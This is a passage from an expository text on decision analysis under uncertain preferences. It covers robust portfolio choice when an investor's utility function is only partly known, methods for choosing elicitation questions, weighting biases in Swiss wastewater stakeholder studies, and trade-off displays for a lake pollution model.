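Where a statute does require an estimate, the memo tells agencies to count only damage within the United States unless the law requires more. This limit is a judgement about whose losses matter, and it could affect the figure as much as the discount rate does. When Anthoff and Tol added up separate costs for their 16 regions, the United States accounted for about 4% of the total.

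Moore and colleagues report that Germany's environment agency publishes two values for the social cost of carbon. The main one is $223 a tonne, with a δ of 1%. The agency recommends the other, $777 with a δ of zero, for checking how much a conclusion depends on the choice of δ. Both figures give extra weight to losses in poorer regions.

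## Choosing investments when the investor's attitude to risk is only partly known

Studies of the social cost of carbon usually describe the curvature of the utility function with one number, η. A financial adviser often has less information, because a client may know that she dislikes risk without being able to say how much. One formula also may not fit her attitude to both small and large losses. In that case, the utility set contains whole utility functions rather than values of η.

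### Stochastic dominance

Suppose the client has £100 to invest for a year, in a deposit account or in one of three funds. Each fund has two equally likely results.

| | Worse result | Better result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | £90 | £130 | £110 |
| Fund B | £80 | £130 | £105 |
| Fund C | £70 | £140 | £105 |
| Deposit | £101 | £101 | £101 |

Anyone who prefers more money to less can rule out fund B, because fund A is at least as likely to reach any given amount and more likely to reach some. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

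Fund A does not dominate fund C in this sense, because only C can reach £140. Second-order stochastic dominance considers only utility functions that are concave as well as increasing, which means that each extra pound adds no more utility than the one before. Someone with such a function never prefers a gamble to its average for certain. Investment X dominates investment Y in the second order if, for every target t,

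average of max(t − X, 0) ≤ average of max(t − Y, 0)

In other words, X's average shortfall is no larger than Y's for any target. For a target of £100, fund A falls short by an average of £5 and fund C by £15. For a target of £140, the averages are £30 and £35. A's average shortfall is no larger than C's at every other target, so a client who dislikes risk can rule out C too.

Neither test can rank fund A against the deposit. The concave functions include a straight line, which ranks investments by their average return alone, and curves so risk-averse that the ranking depends almost entirely on the worst result. One investment can dominate another only if its average and its worst result are both at least as good. Investments with higher average returns usually have larger possible losses, so the tests leave most of the choices an adviser cares about unranked.

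### Turning answers into a portfolio

An adviser can shrink the set by asking questions. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, add the client's answers to the conditions behind stochastic dominance. Hu and Mehrotra proposed a similar method in the same year. Researchers call the approach preference robust optimisation, and it has four steps:

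1. Turn each answer into a constraint. If the client prefers lottery W to lottery Y, then the expected utility of W must be at least that of Y.
2. Add conditions on the shape of the function, such as concavity.
3. For each portfolio, find the function in the set that rates it lowest.
4. Choose the portfolio whose lowest rating is highest.

For example, let the utility of £90 be 0 and that of £130 be 1, so that fund A has an expected utility of 0.5. The adviser asks whether the client would rather have £100 for certain or a lottery with a 55% chance of £130 and otherwise £90. If she takes the £100, its utility is at least 0.55. A concave utility curve lies on or above the straight line between its points at £100 and £130, so the utility of £101 is at least 0.565. Many utility functions are still possible, but the deposit is better than fund A under all of them. If she takes the lottery, the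 utility of £101 could be anywhere from 0.275 to 0.605, so either option could be better.

Shape conditions other than concavity are also possible. Prudence means that the client would rather face an extra risk when she is richer than when she is poorer. An S-shaped function, convex for losses and concave for gains, describes someone who gambles to avoid a loss but is cautious with gains.

The third step can be computed even though the set contains infinitely many curves, because the answers constrain the function only at the amounts that appear in the questions. The unknowns are the function's values at those amounts, and each answer is a linear inequality in them. Concavity is also linear, since it requires only that the slope does not rise from one amount to the next. Between two neighbouring amounts, the lowest concave curve is a straight line, so the analyst can build the worst function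 from straight pieces. Finding it is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. *Addressing Model Ambiguity in the Expected Utility Framework* (Delage, 2014) then replaces this minimisation with an equivalent maximisation, so that a computer can search for the portfolio and its worst function together.

### How cautious the worst case is

In the third step, the worst case depends on the scale, as it did for the town council. Without a fixed scale, the lowest expected utility can be minus infinity. Fixing the utilities of two amounts, as in the example, prevents this but creates another problem, because the lowest concave curve joining the two points is a straight line, which represents someone indifferent to risk. Before the client answers any questions, the deposit's utility could be as low as 0.275, while fund A's is 0.5, so the fund ranks higher under the rule. Delage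 warns that a worst case of this kind "promotes risk neutrality".

Armbruster and Delage therefore also offer a version based on certainty equivalents. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that a person finds as good as the gamble. By this measure, fund A could be worth as little as £90 to a very cautious client, while the deposit is worth £101 to everyone, so the rule now picks the deposit.

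Critics' objection that a worst-case choice follows the most cautious function in the set is largely right for the second version but wrong for the first, at least when the set contains every concave function. Suppose the client took the lottery when the adviser asked. Fund A is then worth between £96.67 and £110 to her, and the rule still picks the deposit. Following the rule could cost her up to £9, while choosing the fund could cost her at most £4.33, so an adviser who wanted to limit her regret would recommend the fund. *Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) acknowledges that the results can be too conservative when the set is large.

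Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study people who are drawn to certain outcomes more strongly than expected utility theory allows. They prove that such people choose as if they had a set of utility functions and valued each lottery at its lowest certainty equivalent. A client like that would want her adviser to value investments the same way. But if the adviser is considering a wide set of utility functions only because the adviser has asked her just one question, the caution reflects the adviser's ignorance and not her attitude to risk.

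### A band around a guessed function

The adviser could instead guess a utility function and keep only the functions close to it. Hu, Bansal and Mehrotra (2012), in *Robust Decision Making using a General Utility Set*, combine this approach with constraints from the investor's own assessments. In their example, a hypothetical investor called John puts $1 into the market and could end up with anything from nothing to $2. Their guess is an S-shaped function that is about twice as steep for losses as for gains. They keep a function if, at every point, its slope is within a certain factor of the guessed function's slope.

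John also assesses an outcome equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $2, and puts its expected utility between 0.50 and 0.55. The guessed function gives about 0.59, so the guess contradicts his assessment. Hu and colleagues measure the width of the band from 0, where only the guess is allowed, to 1, where slopes can range from half to twice the guess's. No function satisfies all the conditions at widths of 0.3 or less.

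| Width of band | Allowed slope, relative to guess | Broad US share index | NASDAQ | Foreign shares | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.4 | 39% | 0% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 1.5 | 3% | 39% | 57% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 2 | 0% | 41% | 58% | under 1% |

Hu and colleagues fix the utilities of $0 and $2. As the band widens, John's money moves from a broad index into the technology-heavy NASDAQ, not into bonds or treasury bills, and after that the portfolio barely changes. But the exact shares are not very reliable, because they depend on how many random points the calculation uses to approximate the utility functions. At the greatest width, raising that number from 900 to 1,200 moved the share in NASDAQ from 41% to 58%, while the worst-case utility stayed at 0.644. Quite different portfolios can therefore be almost equally good by this measure, another case of a flat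 maximum.

A set of utility functions built only from the investor's answers does not depend on a guess, but it stays wide until he has answered enough questions. A band around a guessed function is narrow from the start, but if the guess is poor, the band can exclude his true utility function even though that function is consistent with all his answers.

### Choosing the next question

Clients tire of questions, so it matters which ones an adviser asks. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) compares several ways of using a client's earlier answers to choose the next question. In the main setting, the client dislikes risk, and her utility curve is nowhere more than ten times as steep as a straight line from the worst outcome to the best.

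Suppose those outcomes are nothing and £1,000, with utilities of 0 and 1. Before any questions, the utility of £700 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1. An older method, random utility split, picks a guaranteed amount at random and sets the lottery's chance of winning at the midpoint of the possible utilities for that amount. If it picks £700, the client chooses between £700 for certain and an 85% chance of £1,000. If she takes the £700, the area between the lowest and highest possible utility curves shrinks by 15%.

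The new method, maximum utility split, picks the amount whose utility is most uncertain. At first this is £100, whose utility could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, so the client chooses between £100 and a 55% chance of £1,000. If she takes the £100, the area shrinks by half.

In another variant, random relative utility split, the lottery's two prizes are also chosen at random, and the certain amount is halfway between them. This wastes many questions. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the first 21 answers did not lower the highest possible curve, because most of the questions concerned amounts where that curve was already flat.

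Polyhedral methods come from marketing research, where analysts used them to learn how much customers valued a product's features. To adapt them to money, analysts describe the utility curve by how much it rises between chosen breakpoints. The possible rises form a polytope, and analysts choose each question to cut away a large part of it. The results depend heavily on the breakpoints. With breakpoints at a quarter and three-quarters of the maximum, the first 31 answers left the highest possible curve unchanged, but a single breakpoint at a tenth of the maximum worked much better.

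Chen and colleagues prove that maximum utility split eventually narrows the set to the client's true function if her answers contain no errors. They know of no such proof for the other methods. But the guarantee is far too weak for an adviser to use in deciding when to stop asking questions, because even with the same limit on steepness, it takes about 4,400 questions to ensure that every remaining function is within 0.1 of the true one at every amount. In simulations the set shrinks much faster.

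Shrinking the set quickly also doesn't always improve the advice quickly. For example, doubt about the utility of £100 doesn't matter if none of the client's possible portfolios could fall below £500. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) describes an algorithm that chooses questions to improve the worst-case utility of the final recommendation. The researchers tried it with people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but the questions were about which COVID-19 patients should have priority, not about investments.

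### Tests with simulated investors

In the investment tests, a computer generated the investor's answers from a known utility function. Delage used historical returns for 350 companies from 1993 to 2011. In each trial, the computer chose among ten shares for the coming week using the previous 50 weeks of returns. A portfolio chosen with the investor's true utility function had a certainty equivalent of 0.12% a week. The table shows how far the other methods fell short of that, in percentage points a week.

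| Method | After 5 questions | After 20 | After 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential formula | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| One fitted function made of straight pieces | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Worst case, assuming risk aversion | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Worst case, assuming prudence as well | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The exponential formula did best after five questions, although it was the wrong formula for this investor. More answers could not correct it, and by 80 questions it was clearly the worst. The worst-case method helped most when there were few answers, because it avoided the large loss from relying on one fitted curve. By 80 questions, the worst-case method and the single fitted curve were nearly equal. After 20 questions, every method fell short by more than 0.12 points, so the investor would have preferred cash, which was not one of the options.

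Chen and colleagues simulated an automated adviser that invested $10,000 in five funds and cash, using weekly returns from 2020 to 2023. Every four weeks it could ask one question and rebalance the portfolio. It used an average of the lowest function in the set and the one with the largest area under its curve, rather than the worst function. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between the portfolio's weekly return and the return from using the investor's true function. These gaps are the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

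| Answers | Maximum utility split | Random utility split | Random relative utility split | Polyhedral, breakpoints at ¼ and ¾ | Polyhedral, breakpoint at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 22 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 44 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

Maximum utility split did better with 11 answers than any other method did with 44, but the test may overstate its advantage. The scale ran up to $100,000, so an investment of $10,000 was usually worth about a tenth of the maximum. The method's first question falls at exactly that point when the limit on steepness is ten, and the better polyhedral version has its breakpoint there too. The gap in returns also doesn't measure the investor's loss, since the recommended portfolio sometimes earns more than the ideal one.

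Collecting 44 answers at one question every four weeks takes more than three years. Chen and colleagues assume that the investor's attitude to risk stays the same throughout, which is doubtful for anyone who lived through the markets of 2020 to 2023.

### Wrong and contradictory answers

People make mistakes in interviews, and with a fixed list of questions, some of these show up as contradictions. Suppose the client prefers £100 to a 55% chance of £1,000, but later prefers a 50% chance of £1,000 to £100. The utility of £100 would then have to be at least 0.55 and at most 0.50, so no utility function fits both answers.

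When each question splits the remaining range, the answers cannot contradict each other. The same was true of the questions put to the crayfish expert. The investor in Chen and colleagues' simulation has a utility of about 0.45 for a tenth of the maximum, so she should prefer the 55% lottery in the first question. If she picks the certain amount by mistake, only functions with a utility of at least 0.55 for that amount stay in the set, which permanently excludes her true function. Her later answers will narrow the set around a wrong function, and the adviser will see no sign of the mistake.

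Delage's remedy is a budget for errors. If the client says that she prefers W to Y, the constraint becomes

expected utility of W + δ ≥ expected utility of Y

where δ is zero or more, each answer has its own δ, and all the δs together must not exceed a limit, Γ. A limit of 0.05 is enough to reconcile the two contradictory answers about £100. Restoring the true function after the mistaken first answer would take about 0.10. The problem remains linear, but someone has to choose Γ. If it is too small, the true function may stay outside the set, and a larger Γ makes the set wider and the worst case worse. Hu and colleagues deal with contradictions by widening the band around their guess, which also requires someone to decide how far to go.

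Both remedies assume that the client has one true utility function. *Distributionally Preference Robust Optimization in Multi-Attribute Decision Making* (2022) allows her preferences to vary, so conflicting answers can reflect a real change of mood instead of a mistake. Its method averages over her possible utility functions, much as one can average over rival moral valuations. If the analyst does not know how probable each function is, the method evaluates each investment using the least favorable probabilities in a set.

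### People who do not maximise expected utility

Even honest, consistent answers can mislead an adviser if the client does not weight outcomes by their probabilities. Cumulative prospect theory describes people who judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to give small probabilities too much weight. It replaces the utility function with a value function, v, and adds separate weighting functions for the probabilities of gains and losses.

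Suppose again that the client prefers £100 to a 55% chance of £1,000. If w is her weighting function for gains, her answer implies only that

v(£100) ≥ w(0.55) × v(£1,000)

Suppose an investor chooses a certain £100 over a 55% chance of £1,000. If she treats the 55% chance as though it were 45%, £100 need only be worth 0.45 times as much to her as £1,000 for her to make that choice. An adviser who assumed that she maximised expected utility would put this figure at 0.55 or more, and could conclude that she dislikes risk more than she does.

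Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, treat both the value function and the weighting functions as unknown. This makes the problem harder because the constraint multiplies two unknowns and is no longer linear. They design four types of question whose answers give linear constraints, and use what they learn about the weighting functions to design further questions about the whole value function. Their method then calculates how much cash an investor would have to add to a risky position to make it acceptable under the worst combination of functions in the set. Their tests also used artificial answers.

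Someone still has to supply the reference point. Zhang and colleagues set it at zero in their main model, as do Chen and colleagues when they extend maximum utility split to S-shaped functions. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an adviser may not know at what point a client's attitude to risk changes, and that this point can move.

### Uncertain returns

In these tests the researchers varied what the adviser knew about the investor and kept the method of estimating returns fixed. *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* (2022) also takes the probability distribution as known. Delage examined uncertain returns in a separate experiment with 30 shares, using a set of distributions whose averages and spreads were close to the historical estimates. The portfolio with the best worst-case result across that set outperformed one based on a single estimated distribution 79%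 of the time. That figure cannot be compared with the losses from an unknown utility function, and Delage left open whether one model could handle both kinds of uncertainty.

A rough calculation suggests that uncertainty about returns can matter about as much as uncertainty about the investor's attitude to risk. Suppose a portfolio's weekly returns have a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Fifty weeks of data then estimate its average return with a standard error of about 0.35 points. The worst-case method in Delage's first experiment lost 0.26 points after five questions and 0.06 after 80. The standard error isn't directly comparable with these losses, because an error that affects every portfolio equally doesn't change the choice. But 75 more questions removed most of the loss from not knowing the investor's attitude to risk, whereas halving the standard error would take another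 150 weeks of returns, assuming the market stayed the same.

The utility function, like the discount rate, affects which facts matter. For a client who is indifferent to risk, only the average return of each investment matters. Delage and colleagues found something similar in three problems about which aircraft an airline should buy to maximize average profit. Plans that ignored the spread of possible profits came within 7% of the best plan under every distribution they considered. But a client who fears large losses needs to know how likely those losses are, and 50 weeks of returns may not include any.

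## Swiss wastewater planning: asking the same people in two ways

Researchers who simulate an investor know the utility function behind the answers, so they can check whether a method has recovered it. With real people, the nearest equivalent is to ask the same person again in a different way. Zheng and Lienert (2018), in *Stakeholder interviews with two MAVT preference elicitation philosophies*, did this with ten people who had a stake in a Swiss wastewater decision. There were six options for the infrastructure and 19 objectives to judge them by. ("MAVT" stands for multi-attribute value theory, which adds up weighted scores as before but leaves out probabilities.)

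### Two kinds of interview

In the first interview, Zheng and Lienert built each person's value function from its parts. They obtained the weights with a variant of swing weighting and used bisection to find how value rises along each objective. Suppose sewers overflow on up to 20 days a year. If a resident thinks going from 20 days to 8 is worth as much as going from 8 to none, then 8 days scores 0.5.

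The second interview used a method called UTA-GMS. People compared pairs of made-up wastewater systems, and the analysts worked out which value functions fitted the answers.

For example, suppose only two things matter: the yearly cost per person, from 300 francs down to 200, and the number of overflow days, from 20 down to none. System P costs 200 francs and overflows on 8 days. System Q costs 300 francs and never overflows. Let w be the weight on overflows, and let v be the part of w that someone gains by going from 20 days to 8. P is then worth (1 − w) + v, and Q is worth w. A resident who prefers Q has told the analyst that

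v < 2w − 1

Her weight on overflows must therefore be more than 0.5. Her answer also limits the shape of her value scale. If the weight is 0.6, getting down to 8 days brings less than a third of the full benefit, but if it is 0.8, getting there could bring almost three-quarters. One comparison can't separate the weight from the shape, so the analyst has to infer them together.

Each further comparison adds another inequality. Linear programming can then check, for each pair of actual options, whether one dominates the other under every value function that satisfies all the inequalities.

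The comparisons have to involve made-up systems because comparing only the real options would give too little information. A full ranking of six options contains only five comparisons that don't follow from the others, whereas describing 19 weights and one midpoint on each of 19 scales directly takes at least 37 answers. But a pair of systems that differ in 19 respects is hard to take in, and one of Zheng and Lienert's aims was to design comparisons that would work with so many objectives.

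### How far the answers agreed

The two interviews led to similar best options, but the preferences behind them agreed less well, and for some people they were rather different. Zheng and Lienert think this is largely because people form their preferences while answering. However, the swing interviews came first, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the new type of question and how much from what people had learned or reconsidered in between.

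Lienert, Duygan and Zheng (2016), in *Preference stability over time with multiple elicitation methods*, studied a Swiss wastewater decision with six options, using online surveys and earlier interviews. Ordinary swing weighting and a variant called SMART/SWING gave significantly different weights, and people's weights changed over time with both methods. Ordinary swing weighting gave more stable weights, although people found it slightly harder.

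Even so, an unconventional option, a decentralised system, ranked first or second in 92% of the surveys and interviews. A random ranking would put it in the top two a third of the time. Under every method, protecting the environment and having a system that works well also got more weight than cutting costs.

A strong option can rank first under quite different weights, so agreement on the best option is weak evidence that two interviews measured the same values. That may not matter to a planner who only needs to choose a wastewater system. But the 92% combines first and second places, so it doesn't show how often a different method would have changed the choice.

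The ten interviewees also experienced the two methods differently, and the analysts did different amounts of work for each. Danielson and Ekenberg (2019), in *An improvement to swing techniques for elicitation in MCDM methods*, observe that decision-makers often struggle to understand how weighting methods work.

### Why weights depend on the question

Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, compared five weighting methods in an internet experiment. The methods produced different weights, although they are supposed to measure the same thing. Pöyhönen attributes this to people often using numbers only to show an order of importance, and choosing them from whatever scale the method suggests. The analyst then treats the numbers as exact ratios and rescales them to sum to 1.

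Suppose someone knows only that she cares most about clean rivers, then reliability, then cost. In the SMART method, she starts with the least important attribute and works up, so she might answer 10, 20 and 30. In swing weighting, she gives the most important attribute 100 and works down, so she might answer 100, 90 and 80.

| | Clean rivers | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from 30, 20 and 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
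| Weights from 100, 90 and 80 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

She has expressed the same order twice, but the weight on cost has nearly doubled.

This could also explain why weights barely respond to the range of an attribute. If a cheaper contractor halves the range of costs, she may still rank cost third and give it the same weight.

Another known problem is splitting bias, in which an attribute gains weight when the analyst divides it into parts. Suppose a resident gives 100 points to cost and 80 to the environment, giving the environment a weight of 0.44. The analyst then splits the environment into rivers and groundwater. A consistent resident would divide the 80 points between them. But if the resident considers each slightly less important than cost and gives them 80 and 70, the environment's total weight rises to 0.60. An analyst who lists many environmental objectives and only one for cost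 can therefore influence the result without meaning to.

Earlier researchers had mostly drawn their conclusions from averages over large groups, but Pöyhönen objects that these don't show what individuals do. The average weight could rise by 0.1 because everyone shifts a little, or because one person in five shifts by 0.5. Pöyhönen and two colleagues ran a further experiment, which confirmed that individuals' weights do change when the structure of the objectives changes.

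Most participants in these experiments were students with nothing at stake, and they could not revise their weights after seeing the results. Another of Pöyhönen's experiments found that people who know more about the method can show less bias. Stakeholders who have time to learn the method and check their answers might therefore do better than the students.

People may sometimes have no settled value to report. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued in 1980 that people who face an unfamiliar question often work out what they want while answering it, so the question's wording can shape the answer. The best-known evidence comes from bets. Many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, but ask a higher price to sell the second. A single fixed preference could not produce both answers. Slovic discussed such reversals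 again in a 1995 review of research on how people construct preferences.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. If a resident has a settled weight and reports it with some error, averaging several of her answers should give a better estimate of it. But if she is still making up her mind, her later answers may be better informed, and averaging would give the earlier ones too much influence. Zheng and Lienert take the second possibility seriously and conclude that analysts should help people learn during the interviews.

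### How wide to make the bounds

Suppose the leader of the town council puts the weight on homes at 0.80 but would settle on 0.75 after more thought. With a 0.3 chance of a flood, building is better when the weight is above about 0.77. Building is therefore better at every weight between 0.78 and 0.82, but that interval leaves out her considered view. Widening it to run from 0.70 to 0.90 would include that view, but building would then be better at only some of the weights.

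Salo and Hämäläinen describe the same dilemma. Narrow ranges rule out more options but are more likely to contradict each other. Some software prevents contradictions by showing people what their earlier answers imply. For example, if neither A nor B is more than twice as important as the other, and C is twice as important as B, then C must be between one and four times as important as A. (Salo and Hämäläinen give the upper limit as two, but B can be twice A, and C is twice B.) These limits keep the answers consistent but may suggest an answer to someone who is still making up her mind.

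Repeating the questions gives some idea of how wide the interval should be. Lienert and colleagues recommend using several methods with different groups of stakeholders and asking again later. If the council leader answers 0.80 in one interview and 0.75 in another, the interval should probably include both. It may need to be wider still, since both methods could have the same bias.

The choice of questions also affects how many options the answers can rule out. In *Decision Support by Interval SMART/SWING*, Mustajoki, Hämäläinen and Salo (2005) let people answer with ranges and use any attribute as the reference for comparing the others, not just the most or least important. They ran simulations to develop guidelines for the procedure and studied which reference attribute lets the analyst reject the most options.

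The choice of reference attribute can affect whether a resident's answers settle a decision. Suppose options X and Y cost the same, but X is better by 0.3 on reliability and worse by 0.2 on river quality. X is then better overall if the weight on reliability is more than two-thirds of the weight on river quality. If the analyst uses cost as the reference, a resident might say that reliability and river quality are each between one and two times as important as cost. Reliability could then be anywhere from half to twice as important as river quality, so either option could be better. If the analyst uses river quality as the reference, the resident might say that reliability is between 0.7 and 1.4 times as important. This range also spans a factor of two, but all of it is above two-thirds, so X is better. It therefore helps to ask directly about the attributes on which the leading options conflict.

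If people's numbers really express only an order, the safest course would be to use only that order. However, a complete ranking of 19 objectives leaves the largest weight anywhere between about 0.05 and 1. In *Weighting Under Ambiguous Preferences and Imprecise Differences*, Danielson, Ekenberg and colleagues (2014) propose that people rank the attributes and also indicate roughly how much they differ in importance. The researchers expect this to be less demanding than giving exact weights.

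People can also leave the order partly open. Salo and Hämäläinen describe a method that accepts statements such as "the most important attribute is either cost or quality". The resulting set of weights may not be convex. For example, weights of 0.5 for cost, 0.1 for quality and 0.4 for safety fit this statement, and so do the same weights with cost and quality swapped. But the average of the two gives cost and quality 0.3 each, which makes safety the most important.

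An analyst can also bias the result by asking more about some options than others. Suppose careful questioning has put the value of an existing treatment plant between 0.50 and 0.55, while a new system could be worth anything from 0.3 to 0.9 because nobody has asked much about it. Choosing the option with the best worst case would favour the old plant, even though the midpoint of the new system's range is higher. Salo and Hämäläinen therefore advise analysts to question people equally thoroughly about every option and attribute.

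There is little evidence about how well people set such bounds in practice. In *Lectio Praecursoria*, a talk introducing a doctoral thesis, Mustajoki (2007) says that the technical side of interval methods is well documented but few researchers have studied their practical use. Mustajoki also warns that software can produce convincing results even when people misuse the method.

### Whose values belong in the set

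For a project on Swiss water infrastructure, the research institute Eawag interviewed 27 people to learn who was involved and what interests they had. It wanted to identify both influential people and people with little power whom the decisions might affect. To learn what people wanted, Eawag held 31 interviews with stakeholders it considered important. Whoever decides which stakeholders are important also helps decide which values the analysis includes. Sewers last for decades, so many of the people who will use and pay for them are too young to be interviewed.

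One way to combine the answers is to put everyone's utility functions in the set and reject an option only if nobody would choose it. This protects minorities, but a single resident who cares only about cost can keep the cheapest system on the list, whatever everyone else thinks. That is reasonable for showing where people disagree, but less helpful if the council needs a short list.

The council may then want to leave some views out as unreasonable. An analyst can fairly question an answer that rests on a mistake. If someone gives cost no weight because she wrongly believes that the national government will pay, the analyst can correct her and ask again. But if someone understands the question and still gives the river no weight, the analyst cannot point to any mistake. Excluding that view is a political decision, so people who are accountable for it, such as elected councillors, should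 make it and give their reasons publicly.

Nobody has to rule on a disputed view if the same option is best with and without it.

People may also exaggerate their weights or argue for a decision rule because it favours the option they want. Salo and Hämäläinen suggest agreeing on the rule before anyone gives their preferences, or comparing the results of several rules. They also mention a possible guarantee that everyone in a group gets at least a third of the value of their own favourite option. At Glen Canyon, the power organisations' favourite strategy would give the river guides about 57% of their own favourite's score, so it would meet this standard for them. The guarantee lets everyone's values count, but the percentage depends on which outcome scores zero.

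### Choosing from a display of trade-offs

An analyst can show people the best available combinations of results and let them choose, instead of asking for weights first. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) demonstrates this with a hypothetical town that pollutes its lake with phosphorus. The activities that cause the pollution benefit the economy, but too much phosphorus makes the lake eutrophic, meaning overgrown with algae and hard to restore.

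If X is the amount of phosphorus in the lake this year, next year's amount is

X + town's pollution + natural inflow + X²/(1 + X²) − 0.42X

The fourth term is the phosphorus returning to the water, mainly from the lake bed, and the last is the phosphorus the lake removes. With no further pollution or inflow, the lake recovers if X is below about 0.54. Just above that level, more phosphorus returns than the lake removes, so the water gets worse by itself.

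Singh and colleagues looked for plans that set the town's pollution over 100 years. They used five objectives, each representing a different group of imaginary stakeholders: total discounted utility, the utility of people now, the utility of people in the future, low phosphorus, and a high chance of staying below a critical level. They tested each plan on 10,000 random sequences of natural inflow. A search algorithm found 399 efficient plans, meaning none could do better on one objective without doing worse on another. They also found the plan with the highest expected utility.

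The table compares four of these plans. For each objective, 0 is the worst end of the range and 100 the best. One figure is above 100 because the single plan slightly outperforms the other 399 on the objective it maximises.

| | Highest expected utility | High utility | Compromise | Lowest phosphorus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total expected utility | 104 | 93 | 62 | 5 |
| Utility of people now | 53 | 86 | 72 | 22 |
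| Utility of people in the future | 98 | 94 | 78 | 5 |
| Low phosphorus | 1 | 12 | 59 | 100 |
| Staying below the critical level | 0 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The display shows what people would give up on the other objectives by choosing each plan. For example, moving from the high-utility plan to the compromise loses about 30 points of total utility and gains 47 points on phosphorus. Someone who would accept that trade-off can choose the compromise without stating any weights.

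But the scale can mislead people, much as the range of an attribute can. The plan with the highest expected utility scores 0 for staying below the critical level, which looks disastrous even though the plan has a 98% chance of doing so. The other plans score close to 100 because their chances are between 99% and 100%. People need to see the original figures as well, or they may give far too much importance to a difference of one or two percentage points.

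Singh and colleagues then set minimum standards for phosphorus, economic activity and staying below the critical level, and counted how often each plan met them all. The plan with the highest expected utility failed because it needed a 99% chance of staying below the critical level. It would have met a 97% requirement. Setting the standards therefore involves value judgements too, even though people do it after seeing what is possible.

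Singh and colleagues also tested the plans against uncertainty about the natural inflow, using nine probability distributions and 10,000 sequences from each. The compromise kept the lake from becoming eutrophic in all but 2 of the 90,000 cases. Both plans that favoured utility failed in all 30,000 cases with the highest average inflow. Without changing her values, someone might prefer a high-utility plan if she trusted the original forecast and the compromise if she didn't.

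The decision-makers still have to choose the objectives, set the minimum standards and pick one plan from hundreds. Singh and colleagues had no real stakeholders, so they chose as the compromise the plan whose worst score on any objective was highest. They admit that this rule is ad hoc. It assumes that everyone would give up equal shares of each objective, which they think is doubtful in many real cases.

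Three of the method's five objectives still use a utility function, with parameters that the town's people did not choose. The objective for total utility discounts utility by 2% a year, so utility in 100 years counts for about 13% as much as utility today. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the utility function's parameters.

They believe that seeing the trade-offs can change decisions, but knew of no formal study that had tested such displays on people. If people form preferences while answering questions, they may also form them while looking at a chart, and its scales, colours and highlighted plans could influence those preferences.

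### Finding the weights that favour each option

Another approach is to calculate which weights would make each option best. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, the analyst tries all possible weights, usually by drawing them at random, and reports the share under which each option comes first, called the option's acceptability index.

Salo and Hämäläinen give an example with two attributes. The first option has a higher index than the second when only those two are available, but adding the third option changes this.

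| Option | Scores on the two attributes | Index with two options | Index with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 and 0 | 54% | 31% |
| Second | 0 and 0.6 | 46% | 38% |
| Third | 0.6 and 0.225 | – | 31% |

The second option now has the highest index, although its scores and the first option's are unchanged. The third option is good on the first attribute, so it takes more support from the first option than from the second, as a new candidate can split a party's vote. Salo and Hämäläinen say that such reversals cast some doubt on using the method to make recommendations. The reversals matter less if the analyst only wants to show which weights favour which option.

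A high index can also reflect weights that nobody holds. If the analyst draws the council's weight on homes evenly from 0 to 1, and the chance of a flood is still 0.3, doing nothing has an index of 77%. But within the council's own range of 0.7 to 0.9, building is better at most weights.

The index for doing nothing would still be 77% if the embankment cost £500,000 instead of £2 million. Random weights, like those of a person who ignores ranges, do not reflect the smaller range of costs.

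Analysts can also draw the utility functions at random, but Dias and Vetschera's *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* shows that drawing utility values directly can produce a biased sample. Suppose an analyst draws random utilities for the levels between the worst and the best and puts them in increasing order. With one level in between, there is a 50% chance that its utility is below 0.25 or above 0.75. With nine levels in between, the chance for the middle one is only about 10%, so strongly curved functions become rare just because the analyst used a finer scale.

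After the calculation, the decision-maker only has to judge which option her own weights favour, which can be much easier than stating a weight. The council only has to decide whether saving a home from flooding is worth more than about £167,000. If every councillor is sure that it is, they can build without agreeing on an exact figure. Seeing the £167,000 might still influence them, so it would help to ask what they think before showing them the figure.

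The Swiss case has 19 objectives, so no single threshold separates the options. Each option is best over an 18-dimensional region of weights, which people cannot easily picture or compare with their own values. Most would still need an interviewer's help to work out which region their values fall in.
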